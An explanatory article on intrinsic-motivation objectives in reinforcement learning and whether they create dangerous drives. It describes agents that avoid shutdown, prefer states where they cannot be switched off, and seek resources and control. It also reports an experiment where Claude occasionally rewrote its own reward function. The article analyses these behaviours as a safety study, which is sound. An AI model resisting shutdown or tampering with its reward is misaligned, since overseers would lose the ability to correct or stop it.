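# Intrinsic-Motivation Objectives and AI Safety: Empowerment, Input Entropy and Their Relation to Reward

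## What is an intrinsic objective, and when would it count as a dangerous drive?

In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation means training an agent on a signal it computes from its own experience, either instead of or alongside a score for doing a task. The agent may earn reward for encountering things it failed to predict, reaching unfamiliar places, or getting into situations where its actions make the most difference. The term comes from psychology, where it refers to doing something for its own sake. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives the example of a student who does mathematics homework out of interest, while a classmate does it for the grade.

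The computational version dates from around 1990. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described a controller that earned reward whenever its model of the world became more reliable. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a general-purpose utility function that measures how much an agent can influence what it later senses. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) did the opposite of rewarding curiosity and rewarded agents for keeping their surroundings predictable. Much of this work had a practical motive, because task rewards are often too rare to learn from and skills learned for one task seldom carry over to another.

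An agent that has learned to seek influence or novelty for its own sake may keep seeking it when people want it to stop. How serious this safety risk is depends on what the objectives reward and what agents trained on them come to pursue.

### Learning from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent works in a loop. At each step it receives an input, such as a camera image or a board position, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward. The rule that maps inputs to actions is the agent's policy, which nowadays is usually a neural network. Behind the inputs lies the state of the environment, which the agent may see only in part. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

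$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

Designers usually write a reward for a particular task, such as points in a game or the remaining distance to a target. This is called a task reward, or extrinsic reward. An intrinsic objective does not refer to a task and uses only the agent's inputs, actions or model. Aubret and colleagues class hunger as extrinsic even though it arises inside an animal, because the animal is seeking something in the environment. They adopt a criterion from earlier work by Oudeyer and Kaplan, that an intrinsic reward compares pieces of information without regard to their meaning. A new wallpaper pattern and a new law of physics therefore earn the same reward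 if they carry the same information. Intrinsic rewards also change with experience, so a room may give a reward on the first visit and none on the hundredth, whereas a task reward is a fixed function of the environment.

Designers often combine intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, usually as a weighted sum, $r = \alpha\, r_{\text{int}} + \beta\, r_{\text{ext}}$, where setting $\beta$ to zero leaves the agent without a task.

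### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Most intrinsic objectives are defined using a few quantities from information theory. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions and derives many of the objectives from a single principle.

Entropy is the average unpredictability of a random variable, $H[x] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(x)]$. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

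Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, $I[x;y] = H[x] - H[x \mid y]$. Suppose an agent presses each of four buttons equally often, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which button it pressed. If each of two lamps is wired to two of the buttons, the agent's four actions have only two distinguishable effects. Seeing which lamp is lit leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the button, so the mutual information between button and lamp is 1 bit.

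KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, \tau] = \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(x) - \log \tau(x)]$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because it depends on the order in which they are compared. The nine-in-ten coin diverges from a fair coin by 0.53 bits, while the fair coin diverges from the nine-in-ten coin by 0.74 bits.

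### The family of intrinsic objectives

Some of these measures existed long before anyone used them to reward an agent. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, dates his prediction-error agent to 1990, a version that rewards improvement in prediction to 1991, and one that rewards information gain to 1995. But the statistician D. V. Lindley had already proposed information gain in 1956 as a way to value an experiment. Hafner and colleagues credit skill discovery to a 2016 paper by Gregor and colleagues. Berseth and colleagues took their inspiration for surprise minimisation from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory of how organisms keep themselves within a narrow and predictable range of conditions. They name two 2019 papers, by Hazan and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, that instead maximise the entropy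 of the states an agent visits.

| Objective | What it rewards | First proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Inputs that the agent's world model predicted badly | 1990; improvement in prediction, 1991 (Schmidhuber) |
| Information gain | Inputs likely to reduce the agent's uncertainty about the world or its own model | 1956 in statistics; 1995 as a reward for agents |
| Input entropy | Rare and varied inputs | Early forms from 1991; entropy of visited states, 2019 |
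| Empowerment | Being able to affect later inputs in many distinguishable ways | 2005 (Klyubin and colleagues) |
| Skill discovery | A repertoire of skills that lead to recognisably different inputs | 2016 |
| Surprise minimisation | Inputs to which the agent's model gives high probability | Friston's work of 2009–2010; 2019 as the SMiRL reward (Berseth and colleagues) |

Intrinsic objectives differ in how they reward watching a television that shows static. Nobody can predict the next frame, so an agent rewarded for raw prediction error can watch indefinitely and keep receiving reward. An agent rewarded for input entropy can do the same. Under information gain, the reward stops once the agent has learned that the static has no pattern. Empowerment doesn't reward the static itself, because the agent's actions have no effect on it, but a remote control could increase empowerment by letting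 the agent change what is on the screen. An agent trained to minimise surprise does best to leave the room or switch the set off.

In skill discovery, the designer gives the policy an extra input, a code $z$ that stands for a skill, and rewards the agent when $z$ can be worked out from the behaviour that followed. To earn this reward, the agent must behave differently for different codes. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as an application of empowerment that is useful because the resulting skills help an agent adapt quickly to new tasks. Designers typically use intrinsic rewards in this way, as a means of getting the exploration or skills they want.

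"Intrinsically motivated" therefore doesn't describe a single disposition. Maximising input entropy and minimising surprise encourage opposite behaviour, so a safety argument against one may not apply to the other.

### The objective and the drive

Training an agent on an objective does not guarantee that it will seek whatever the objective measures. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, made the general case in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He based his argument on how reward works in model-free policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy directly, without an explicit model of the world to plan with. In these algorithms, reward scales each update, making the computations that led to a rewarded action more likely to recur in similar situations.

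In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network processes trash and cans, so the resulting updates strengthen routines for recognising and carrying trash. They don't strengthen any routine for getting the button pressed. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, its training still gives it no motive to seize the button.

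Turner argues that training agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects just as much for whatever goes along with reward. For example, if the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim for it.

The same applies to intrinsic objectives. Suppose a designer rewards prediction error in a building where the new things are always behind doors. The agent may learn a general tendency to look for novelty, or it may learn a habit of opening doors, which would persist in a building where it already knows every room. The word "drive" is best kept for a lasting disposition that the agent acts on across many situations. We cannot tell from the objective alone which drive, if any, the agent has acquired.

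Writers disagree about how far this argument reaches. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the view of the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. One reason is that a simple outer algorithm can train a network that plans internally, and that planning may aim at reward. Turner (TurnTrout) partly concedes the point. He suspects that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation consists of search at the moment of choice, and he expects AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as an explicit reward maximiser, to pursue reward itself. Similarly, an agent that calculates its own empowerment before each move and goes where the figure is highest pursues its objective directly, because the objective is its decision rule. Turner's distinction has most force for policies that learned from an intrinsic reward and no longer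 use it to choose actions.

In a follow-up, TurnTrout withdrew his argument that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They are presumably trained on at least as much text about curiosity and power. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. His main evidence is an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, in which he counts 8 such edits in 33,000 trials. That result is reassuring about tampering but about little else. As he says, nobody has a reliable test of why a model took a given action, and a model could choose its actions for the sake of reward without editing its reward function.

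de Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026 on reward in natural agents, finds a similar tension there. Reward has to be simple enough to match innate signals, and it also has to be something an agent tries to achieve. One quantity may not be able to do both jobs.

We can't read an agent's motives, so its choices are the best evidence of them. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and his follow-up proposes a threshold of more than 70% of choices across diverse tasks. A comparable test for a curiosity drive would check whether the agent gives something up for novelty in places unlike its training environment, with the training signal switched off.

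### Three tests for a drive

A lasting drive can still be harmless, as when a robot opens every door it passes and is only a nuisance. For a drive to matter much for safety, it should meet three conditions. First, it should be open-ended, because otherwise the agent would eventually satisfy it and stop. Second, it should favour resources, control or continued operation, because otherwise the agent would have little reason to compete with anyone. Third, it should be indifferent to what people prefer, because otherwise their objections would count against pursuing it. These conditions apply to what a trained agent does. Applying them to an objective shows only what an agent would do if it pursued that objective faithfully.

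A drive is open-ended if no reachable state satisfies it for good. Whether this is so depends on the environment as well as the objective. Schmidhuber described how a controller rewarded for prediction errors becomes "bored" as its model improves, because the errors shrink. In a small and orderly world this drive runs out. Random events, however, keep producing errors and therefore reward, so he rewarded improvement in the model's predictions instead. In his experiment, with 100 states and partly random reactions, the curious system reduced its model's error up to ten times faster than random search, because it stopped spending time where there was nothing to learn. A reward for learning still lasts as long as there is something left to learn, and Hafner and colleagues think it unlikely that an agent in a complex environment would ever learn everything. A drive to minimise surprise may be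 satisfied for good in a quiet room, but in an unstable world, as Berseth and colleagues point out, the agent has to reach a predictable situation and then keep acting to stay in it.

Empowerment is the objective that most clearly rewards resources and control. Klyubin and colleagues motivated the measure with sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, all of which they interpreted as having more options. Empowerment is zero for an agent with no control over what it senses, which presumably includes an agent that someone has switched off. Information gain and input entropy contain no term for money or survival, but an agent has to keep running to gain information or raise its input entropy, so continued operation is useful to it as a means, much as it would be for an agent with almost any other goal. TurnTrout traces this idea to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro.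 A drive may meet the condition whether it rewards resources and control directly or only makes them useful as a means, but the remedy could differ, since an agent that needs resources only as a means has less use for them once its goal is met.

None of the objectives in the table refers to people's preferences. Klyubin and colleagues define what an agent does solely by what it perceives, and they say that what other agents perceive of its actions does not matter. They imagine a creature that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Empowerment favours keeping both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful. People's preferences affect such a measure only through their effects on the agent's own inputs. The objective is otherwise indifferent to them, so doing harm does not in itself raise its value.

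Adding a task reward makes the objective reflect some of what the designer wants, but the intrinsic term still does not depend on those preferences. If the two terms have equal weight, an action that adds 3 units of novelty and reduces task reward by 2 units raises the total by 1. Preferences that the designer left out of the task reward have no weight in the total.

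## What does an agent do when it maximises its own influence?

Klyubin and colleagues took the idea of empowerment from communication theory. They treated the world as a channel that carries information from the agent's actions to the agent's own inputs one or more steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information the agent could send through it by choosing its actions.

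### From channel capacity to counting states

For an agent in state $s$ that looks $n$ steps ahead, the definition is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I[A; S' \mid s]$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S'$ is the input the agent receives afterwards, and $p(a)$ is a probability distribution over the possible sequences. The maximum is taken over these distributions, so the formula uses the one that gives the highest value, whatever the agent actually does. Most work on empowerment assumes that the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and cannot react to what it sees along the way.

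In a deterministic world, calculating empowerment reduces to counting the distinguishable results the agent can reach. The mutual information is $H[S'] - H[S' \mid A]$. Each action sequence has exactly one result, so knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the result, and the second term is zero. The first term, the entropy of the results, is highest when the agent makes every reachable result equally likely. With $N$ distinguishable results, empowerment is therefore $\log_2 N$ bits. In the earlier example of four buttons and two lamps, $N$ is 2 and empowerment is 1 bit. Wiring a hundred more buttons to the same two lamps would not raise it.

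Empowerment is zero if the outcome is the same whatever the agent does (*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, 2012). It is also zero if the outcome is random in the same way for every action. Influence that the agent cannot observe does not increase empowerment (*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, 2021).

### Keeping options and using them

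An agent can have many options without ever using them. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates potential empowerment, the capacity defined above, from effective empowerment, the mutual information that the agent's actual behaviour achieves. In the paper's example, a hiker maximises potential empowerment by climbing to a mountain's peak, where many trails begin, and staying there, but maximises effective empowerment by walking down a different trail each time.

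The difference is easy to calculate in a small world. An agent begins in a start state that it must leave at once. It can enter an off state, a corridor with one exit, or a hall with seven exits. It can wait in the corridor or the hall for any length of time, but once it enters the off state or an exit, it can never leave.

| State | Possible next states | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Off state, corridor or hall | 1.58 bits |
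| Off state | Off state only | 0 bits |
| Corridor | Corridor (by waiting) or its exit | 1 bit |
| Hall | Hall (by waiting) or one of seven exits | 3 bits |
| Any exit | The same exit only | 0 bits |

An agent that goes wherever potential empowerment is highest enters the hall. Waiting there keeps 3 bits and leaving gives 0, so it waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it waits forever and never uses the exits that make the hall valuable. Planning further ahead does not make it leave, because with a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the hall for good is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$ bits, leaving after ten steps is worth 19.5, and staying in the corridor is worth 10.

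Realised empowerment leads to very different behaviour. Over two steps from the start, the agent can produce eleven distinguishable results: the off state, the corridor, the hall and eight exits. An agent that realises the full $\log_2 11 = 3.46$ bits has to produce each of them equally often. It leaves by an exit in eight runs out of eleven and switches itself off in one, because the off state counts as a result that it can bring about.

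### Estimating empowerment with a decoder

The standard method for computing channel capacity, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, works through every action sequence and every state. An agent with 12 actions that looks 15 steps ahead has about 15 million billion possible sequences. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) replaces this enumeration with neural networks that learn to estimate the capacity from images.

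Their method depends on a guessing game. One network, the source, proposes action sequences. Another network, the decoder, sees only the situation before and after a sequence and guesses which actions came in between. If the decoder can tell the sequences apart by their results, the actions had distinguishable effects. Writing $q$ for the probability that the decoder gives to a sequence, the estimate is

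$$I[A;S' \mid s] \;\geq\; H[A \mid s] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(a \mid s', s)\right]$$

The first term on the right measures how varied the actions are. The second is never positive, and gets closer to zero as the decoder improves. With the four buttons and two lamps, the actions have 2 bits of entropy. Given which lamp is lit, a well-trained decoder assigns probability one half to each of the two buttons that could have lit it, so the estimate is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit, the correct value. A decoder that has learned nothing assigns one quarter to each button, so the estimate is $2 - 2 = 0$. The shortfall is the KL divergence between the correct probabilities and the decoder's, which is why the estimate is a lower bound. Hafner and colleagues get a bound of the same kind as one term of a joint divergence.

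Training alternates between the two networks. The decoder learns from past experience. The source shifts towards sequences that the decoder can identify, under a constraint that stops the entropy term from growing without limit. A further output learns to predict the empowerment of a state directly, and the agent uses this prediction to choose its moves. The method does not need a model of how the environment works.

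*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes a simpler version that rewards the agent at every step. The reward is $\log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $q$ is the decoder and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. The average reward cannot exceed the information that the current policy transmits, which cannot exceed the state's empowerment. The reward can therefore underestimate empowerment because the decoder is poor or because the policy does not vary its actions enough.

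This detail changes how the agent behaves in the hall. An agent that always waits there transmits no information and earns nothing under Belikov's reward, even though the hall has 3 bits of potential empowerment. With a perfect decoder and a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy waits with probability 0.72 at each step and otherwise takes an exit at random, so it leaves after fewer than four steps on average. The usual approximation to empowerment thus removes the hoarding behaviour that the exact measure produces, at least where the agent cannot undo its choices. Where it can, it has no such reason to leave, and Belikov points out that it could stay in a small area, switching among the many states within reach.

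Most large-scale work is on realised rather than potential empowerment. Skill-discovery methods have scaled to continuous control from images, but they maximise the information that a set of skills transmits. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional, continuous environments. The evidence about agents that accumulate options therefore comes from small simulations.

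### Experiments in mazes and block worlds

The earliest example was a 10 × 10 maze in which the agent could move in four directions or stay put. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for all five-step sequences from every cell. The values ran from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent could reach 11 cells from the worst position and about 46 from the best. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covered only five steps. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) reports a similar pattern in a 16 × 16 grid where moves often failed. The agent added up empowerment over time, and states that gave access to many others had the highest values.

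Klyubin and colleagues also put a box in an open grid. When the agent could both push and sense the box, empowerment was highest next to it, because different routes to the same cell left the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, every cell had the same empowerment. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent could sense it, because it only blocked the way.

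Mohamed and Rezende first checked their estimator in rooms with at most 400 states, where they could compute empowerment exactly. In a world of two rooms, the estimates from pixels correlated almost perfectly with the exact values, and empowerment was highest in the same places. They then tried worlds too large for the exact method, always with a horizon of five steps and no external reward. In one world, a key opened a door between two rooms. Empowerment peaked around the key until the agent picked it up, and then peaked near the door. Ji and colleagues got a comparable result in a small grid, where the agent fetched a key and carried it to the middle of the region it opened.

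Other worlds contained a threat. In a maze slowly filling with lava, the agent could protect itself only by building a wall across the entrance to a corridor. At each step it compared the expected empowerment after each of nine actions, and it built the wall. In a simple 3D simulation, a predator chased the agent, and any capture moved the agent to a random place. The agent learned to escape. It received no reward for survival in either world. Random relocation breaks the connection between the agent's actions and where it ends up, and that alone is enough to lower its empowerment.

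Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, asked whether an agent would rebuild its surroundings. Their agents could move and could pick up, place or destroy blocks in a world modelled on Minecraft. Before each action, the agent used a perfect simulator to try 1,000 random 15-step action sequences from every state it could enter next. For each of those states, it counted the different locations where the sequences ended, and it then took the action that led to the state with the highest count.

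The same rule led agents with different bodies to shape their worlds differently. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug holes and built staircases. A flying agent cleared away the blocks in the middle, which were only obstacles to it. An agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was for all 1,000 turns. It could have dug down but could not have got back up, so digging would have left it with fewer options. Yet the places it could reach by digging still counted towards its empowerment, as in the hall example, although nobody designed the experiment to show this.

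Salge and colleagues then divided the world with a stream of lava that killed the agent on contact. A dead agent's commands had no effect, so its empowerment was zero, and this was the only penalty for dying. The agent usually carried a block to the stream, placed it over the lava and crossed to the larger side. When the lava spread over open ground instead, some agents dug tunnels, some built an island, and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench.

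Before each move, these agents calculated their empowerment or got it from a trained network. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what happens when an agent actually maximises empowerment in worlds of this size, but weak evidence of how a policy would behave if empowerment were only its training reward.

### Empowerment and the three tests

The experiments support the condition about resources, control and continued operation. The agents sought out keys, boxes and bridges without being rewarded for using them. Shutdown leaves an agent with one possible future, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$, the lowest possible value. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) treats zero empowerment as equivalent to death, and describes maximising empowerment as a natural drive for "death aversion".

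The risk of shutdown alone lowers empowerment. Suppose that people switch off an agent in the hall with probability $p$ at each step, whatever it does, and that nobody can switch it off in the corridor. A fraction $p$ of its choices in the hall have no effect, so the hall's empowerment falls to $3(1-p)$ bits. With a discount factor of 0.9, the hall and the corridor are each worth 10 bits in total when $p$ is one in six. If the risk is any higher, the agent prefers a corridor with one exit to a hall with seven, only because nobody can switch it off in the corridor.

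Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) conclude in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that power-seeking can follow directly from maximising empowerment, without any further goal for the power to serve. This is nearly true by definition for an agent built to maximise potential empowerment. They also claim that AIXI, the theoretical reward maximiser, maximises empowerment, which is less convincing. Their argument relies on a term that pulls a learning version of AIXI towards the optimal policy. As that term shrinks, the variational estimate gets closer to the true mutual information, but a more accurate estimate of the agent's influence does not mean that the agent has more influence. The paper contains no experiments.

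Empowerment does not account for what others prefer, but maximising it need not lead to conflict. Salge and colleagues note that a second climbing agent could immediately use the staircase that the first had built. The same world suited a flying agent much less well, but the builder's objective took no account of this. Their 2013 introduction describes work by Capdepuy on several agents that each maximise their own empowerment. In some environments one agent can gain only what another loses, but in others selfish maximisation leaves every agent with high empowerment. Proposals to maximise human empowerment apply the measure to a human's actions and inputs instead of the agent's.

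Whether the drive is open-ended is less clear. Empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of inputs that the agent can tell apart, so it has a ceiling in any finite world. In the 100-cell maze, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from every other. Its empowerment is therefore $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits everywhere, and it has no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge, Glackin and Polani call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent in the hall also has nothing more to gain, but it still has 3 bits to lose and would resist being moved. In a small, closed world, then, the agent eventually stops seeking more influence but still tries to keep what it has. The real world is large and open, so an agent there could keep adding to what it can sense and do for a very long time.

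### Horizons, estimators and what the measure counts

The agent's behaviour depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. A box six steps away adds nothing to five-step empowerment. In the runs with spreading lava, the agents at first behaved much as if the lava were not there, because the early flow cut off few of the places they could reach. Ji and colleagues varied the discount factor in a grid divided by a narrow door. With a factor of 0.5, empowerment was high at the door and in the middle of each half; with 0.95, it was concentrated around the door. A longer horizon captures more of the consequences of an action, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, and if the horizon is too long for the size of the world, all positions have about the same empowerment.

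Crude estimators distort behaviour too, usually by making the agent miss options. If one random action sequence in a thousand leads to some location, a sample of 1,000 sequences misses it 37% of the time. Salge and colleagues saw advantages in this, since it favours places that the agent can reach by several routes, and the randomness helps the agent leave positions where every single step appears to reduce its empowerment. They also mention a drawback, which is that an agent's model may predict only noise in unfamiliar territory, so the agent estimates low empowerment there and stays away, whereas a curious agent would explore. Either kind of error might make an agent seek less influence, but this should not be counted as a safety measure, because a better estimator would remove the error.

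Designers also decide which inputs and actions count towards empowerment. Salge and colleagues counted only the agent's location, so blocks mattered only where they affected movement. If an agent's input included a record of all its past actions, every sequence would produce a different input and every state would again have equal empowerment. Empowerment also depends heavily on whether the agent can react as it goes. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), the skill-discovery paper by Gregor and colleagues, describes a square full of traps, where the safe moves depend on the cell and moves succeed only some of the time. An agent that commits to a fixed sequence of moves soon loses track of its position and falls into a trap. Empowerment computed over fixed sequences is therefore very low in the square, and an agent maximising it stays in a safe corridor outside. An agent that checks its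 position before each move can navigate the square.

Even a perfect estimate of empowerment would not measure the size of an agent's effect on the world. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) links empowerment-like quantities analytically to how sensitive the dynamics are to the agent's actions, and an agent can have very fine control over something trivial. Ji and colleagues prove that in continuous worlds an agent can have any number of distinguishable skills whose results all lie within an arbitrarily small distance of each other. Its empowerment then grows without limit, although the choice of skill makes almost no difference to any reward that varies smoothly. A dial with 1,024 readable positions gives an agent 10 bits of empowerment, while a lever that opens or closes a dam gives it 1 bit. An agent maximising empowerment would therefore choose the dial over the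 lever, and if it had the lever, flooding the valley would contribute to its empowerment only as one of two distinguishable results.

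## What happens when an agent seeks varied inputs, or avoids surprising ones?

Empowerment measures only the differences that an agent's own actions make to its inputs. Input entropy measures all the variety in those inputs, whatever causes it, so an agent can raise it without controlling or learning anything. Surprise minimisation penalises that variety. Researchers have trained agents to seek varied inputs and to avoid surprising ones, mostly in video games, and the agents' behaviour depended as much on the game as on the objective.

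### Knowledge and noise

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, split the entropy of an agent's inputs into two parts. Let $o$ be the input and $x$ the agent's latent variables, which are the things it must infer because it cannot see them directly, such as its position or the rules of a game. Then

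$$H[o] = I[o;x] + H[o \mid x]$$

The first term is the information that the input gives about the latent variables. The second is the unpredictability that would remain in the input if the agent knew those variables exactly. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and its camera shows the room behind one of 256 equally likely patterns of static. The picture has 10 bits of entropy, of which 2 bits identify the room and 8 are noise.

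Now suppose the robot faces a screen that each moment shows an image picked at random from 256 equally likely ones. The robot's input has 8 bits of entropy. The images reveal nothing about the rest of the world, and the robot's actions don't affect them, so it gains 0 bits of knowledge and 0 bits of control. If it instead spread its time evenly over a maze of 100 cells, its position would supply only 6.64 bits. An agent that maximises input entropy therefore scores higher in front of the screen. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem.

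How much of the entropy is noise depends on what the agent is trying to infer. If $x$ includes the image currently on the screen, every frame gives 8 bits of information about $x$, and the agent is drawn to the screen again. The screen eventually stops providing information about the agent's model of the world, but it keeps providing information about the world's current state. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) observed this effect in the shooting game Doom in *Information is Power*. An agent rewarded for information about the current state turned until a monster was close, then kept it in the centre of its view, where the monster's random movements supplied new information at every step.

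### Which rewards fade

State-entropy maximisation rewards an agent for spreading its time evenly over the states of its environment. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan et al., 2018) proposes an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, it estimates how often the policies found so far visit each state, assigns higher rewards to less-visited states, trains a new policy on those rewards and adds it to the collection. When the objective is entropy, the reward for a state $s$ is $-\log d(s)$ plus a constant, where $d(s)$ is the share of time spent there. Leaving out the constant, the reward is 1 bit for a state that takes up half the agent's time and 6.64 bits for one that takes up 1%.

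Even a method that maximises variety directly need not produce a policy that seeks variety. The algorithm returns a mixture of policies, and the variety may come only from the differences between them. For example, one policy could always go to the left-hand corner and another always to the right.

For prediction-error curiosity, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as

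$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi$ is a network that condenses an input into a short list of features. As with Schmidhuber's controller, the reward fades in an orderly world but not where outcomes are random. With random outcomes, the average reward of an agent with a perfect model equals the entropy of the outcome, so the agent still receives 8 bits per frame on average from the screen.

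One option is to train the features $\phi$ to identify the action the agent took between two successive inputs, which should make them keep information about what the agent controls and discard the rest. This ought to filter out a screen that the agent cannot affect, but perhaps not one that changes channel when the agent presses a button.

Random network distillation (RND) changes the agent's prediction target to the output of a second network, which has fixed, random weights and turns each input into a list of numbers. The agent's predictor learns to reproduce those numbers. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) names four causes of prediction error: too little training on similar inputs, randomness in the target, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first indicates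 novelty. RND removes the randomness, because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, and the model's limits, because the designer can give the predictor enough capacity to match the target. After the predictor has trained on all 256 images many times, the agent should get almost no reward for watching the screen.

The table compares the rewards, with prediction error measured as a negative log probability and the screen counted as part of the state.

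| Reward | At the random screen, after long training | In an orderly world that the agent has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Input or state entropy | Stays at 8 bits a frame | Lasts while the agent keeps varying what it sees |
| Prediction error | Stays at 8 bits a frame | Fades |
| Random network distillation | Fades | Fades |
| Information gain about the world model | Fades | Fades |
| Information gain about the current state | Stays at 8 bits a frame | Fades |
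| Surprise minimisation | Stays at −8 bits a frame | Lasts, and is highest where nothing changes |

A reward that fades as inputs become familiar makes an open-ended drive less likely, but only if the agent can run out of unfamiliar inputs. The RND reward rises again as soon as something unfamiliar appears.

### Curious agents in games

The large-scale study trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as their only reward. Agents that used action-based features still scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game's emulator broke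 down.

Burda and colleagues attribute much of this to how the games were designed. Designers place new scenery and harder challenges where a player who makes progress will find them, so seeking novelty and scoring points often require the same behaviour. Where they required different behaviour, or where the agent explored poorly, curiosity could do worse than random play, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. The success in other games is therefore weak evidence that curiosity would lead to behaviour people want in environments that nobody designed to reward it.

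The study also moved Mario agents to new levels. Agents trained on the first level learned the second faster than agents starting from scratch. On a third level, where the scene changed from day to night, only the agents with action-based features benefited from earlier training. Because the agents kept training on the curiosity reward in the new levels, the result shows that skills transferred, but not whether the agents had acquired a lasting drive for novelty.

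The noisy TV is a real problem as well as a thought experiment. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end, agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with an added curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze that the agents could switch to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after much longer training.

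The effect had not appeared in the earlier experiments on ordinary games, but it did in later work on RND. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of locked doors and traps, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next input ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The experimenters had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next, and these errors kept earning it reward. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity bonus and 8,152 for one with the RND bonus.

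Without the game score as a reward, RND agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. They picked up keys and opened doors because doing so led to new rooms. Once these interactions became repetitive, the agents had no incentive to continue, and their scores fell. A reward that fades with repetition should produce this decline, whereas an agent that valued keys in themselves would have kept collecting them.

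The scores are a poor guide to how well a particular bonus works. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses in the same underlying agent and found that an older one, based on estimated visit counts, matched the recent ones on Montezuma's Revenge with about 5,000 points. Its version of RND omitted other techniques that had been critical to the original result. Much of an agent's apparent curiosity may come from the learning algorithm used with the bonus.

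### The dark-room objection

The best strategy for an agent that minimises surprise appears to be to find a dark, silent room and stay there. Critics raise this "dark-room problem" against Friston's free-energy principle, because animals plainly do not live that way. They also raise it against artificial agents built on similar ideas.

Berseth and colleagues reply that real surroundings keep changing, so the agent has to act to get the predictability of a dark room. A robot outdoors is exposed to sun, rain and snow even if it stays still. Building a shelter brings unfamiliar experiences at first, but the inside is more predictable than the weather for as long as the shelter stands.

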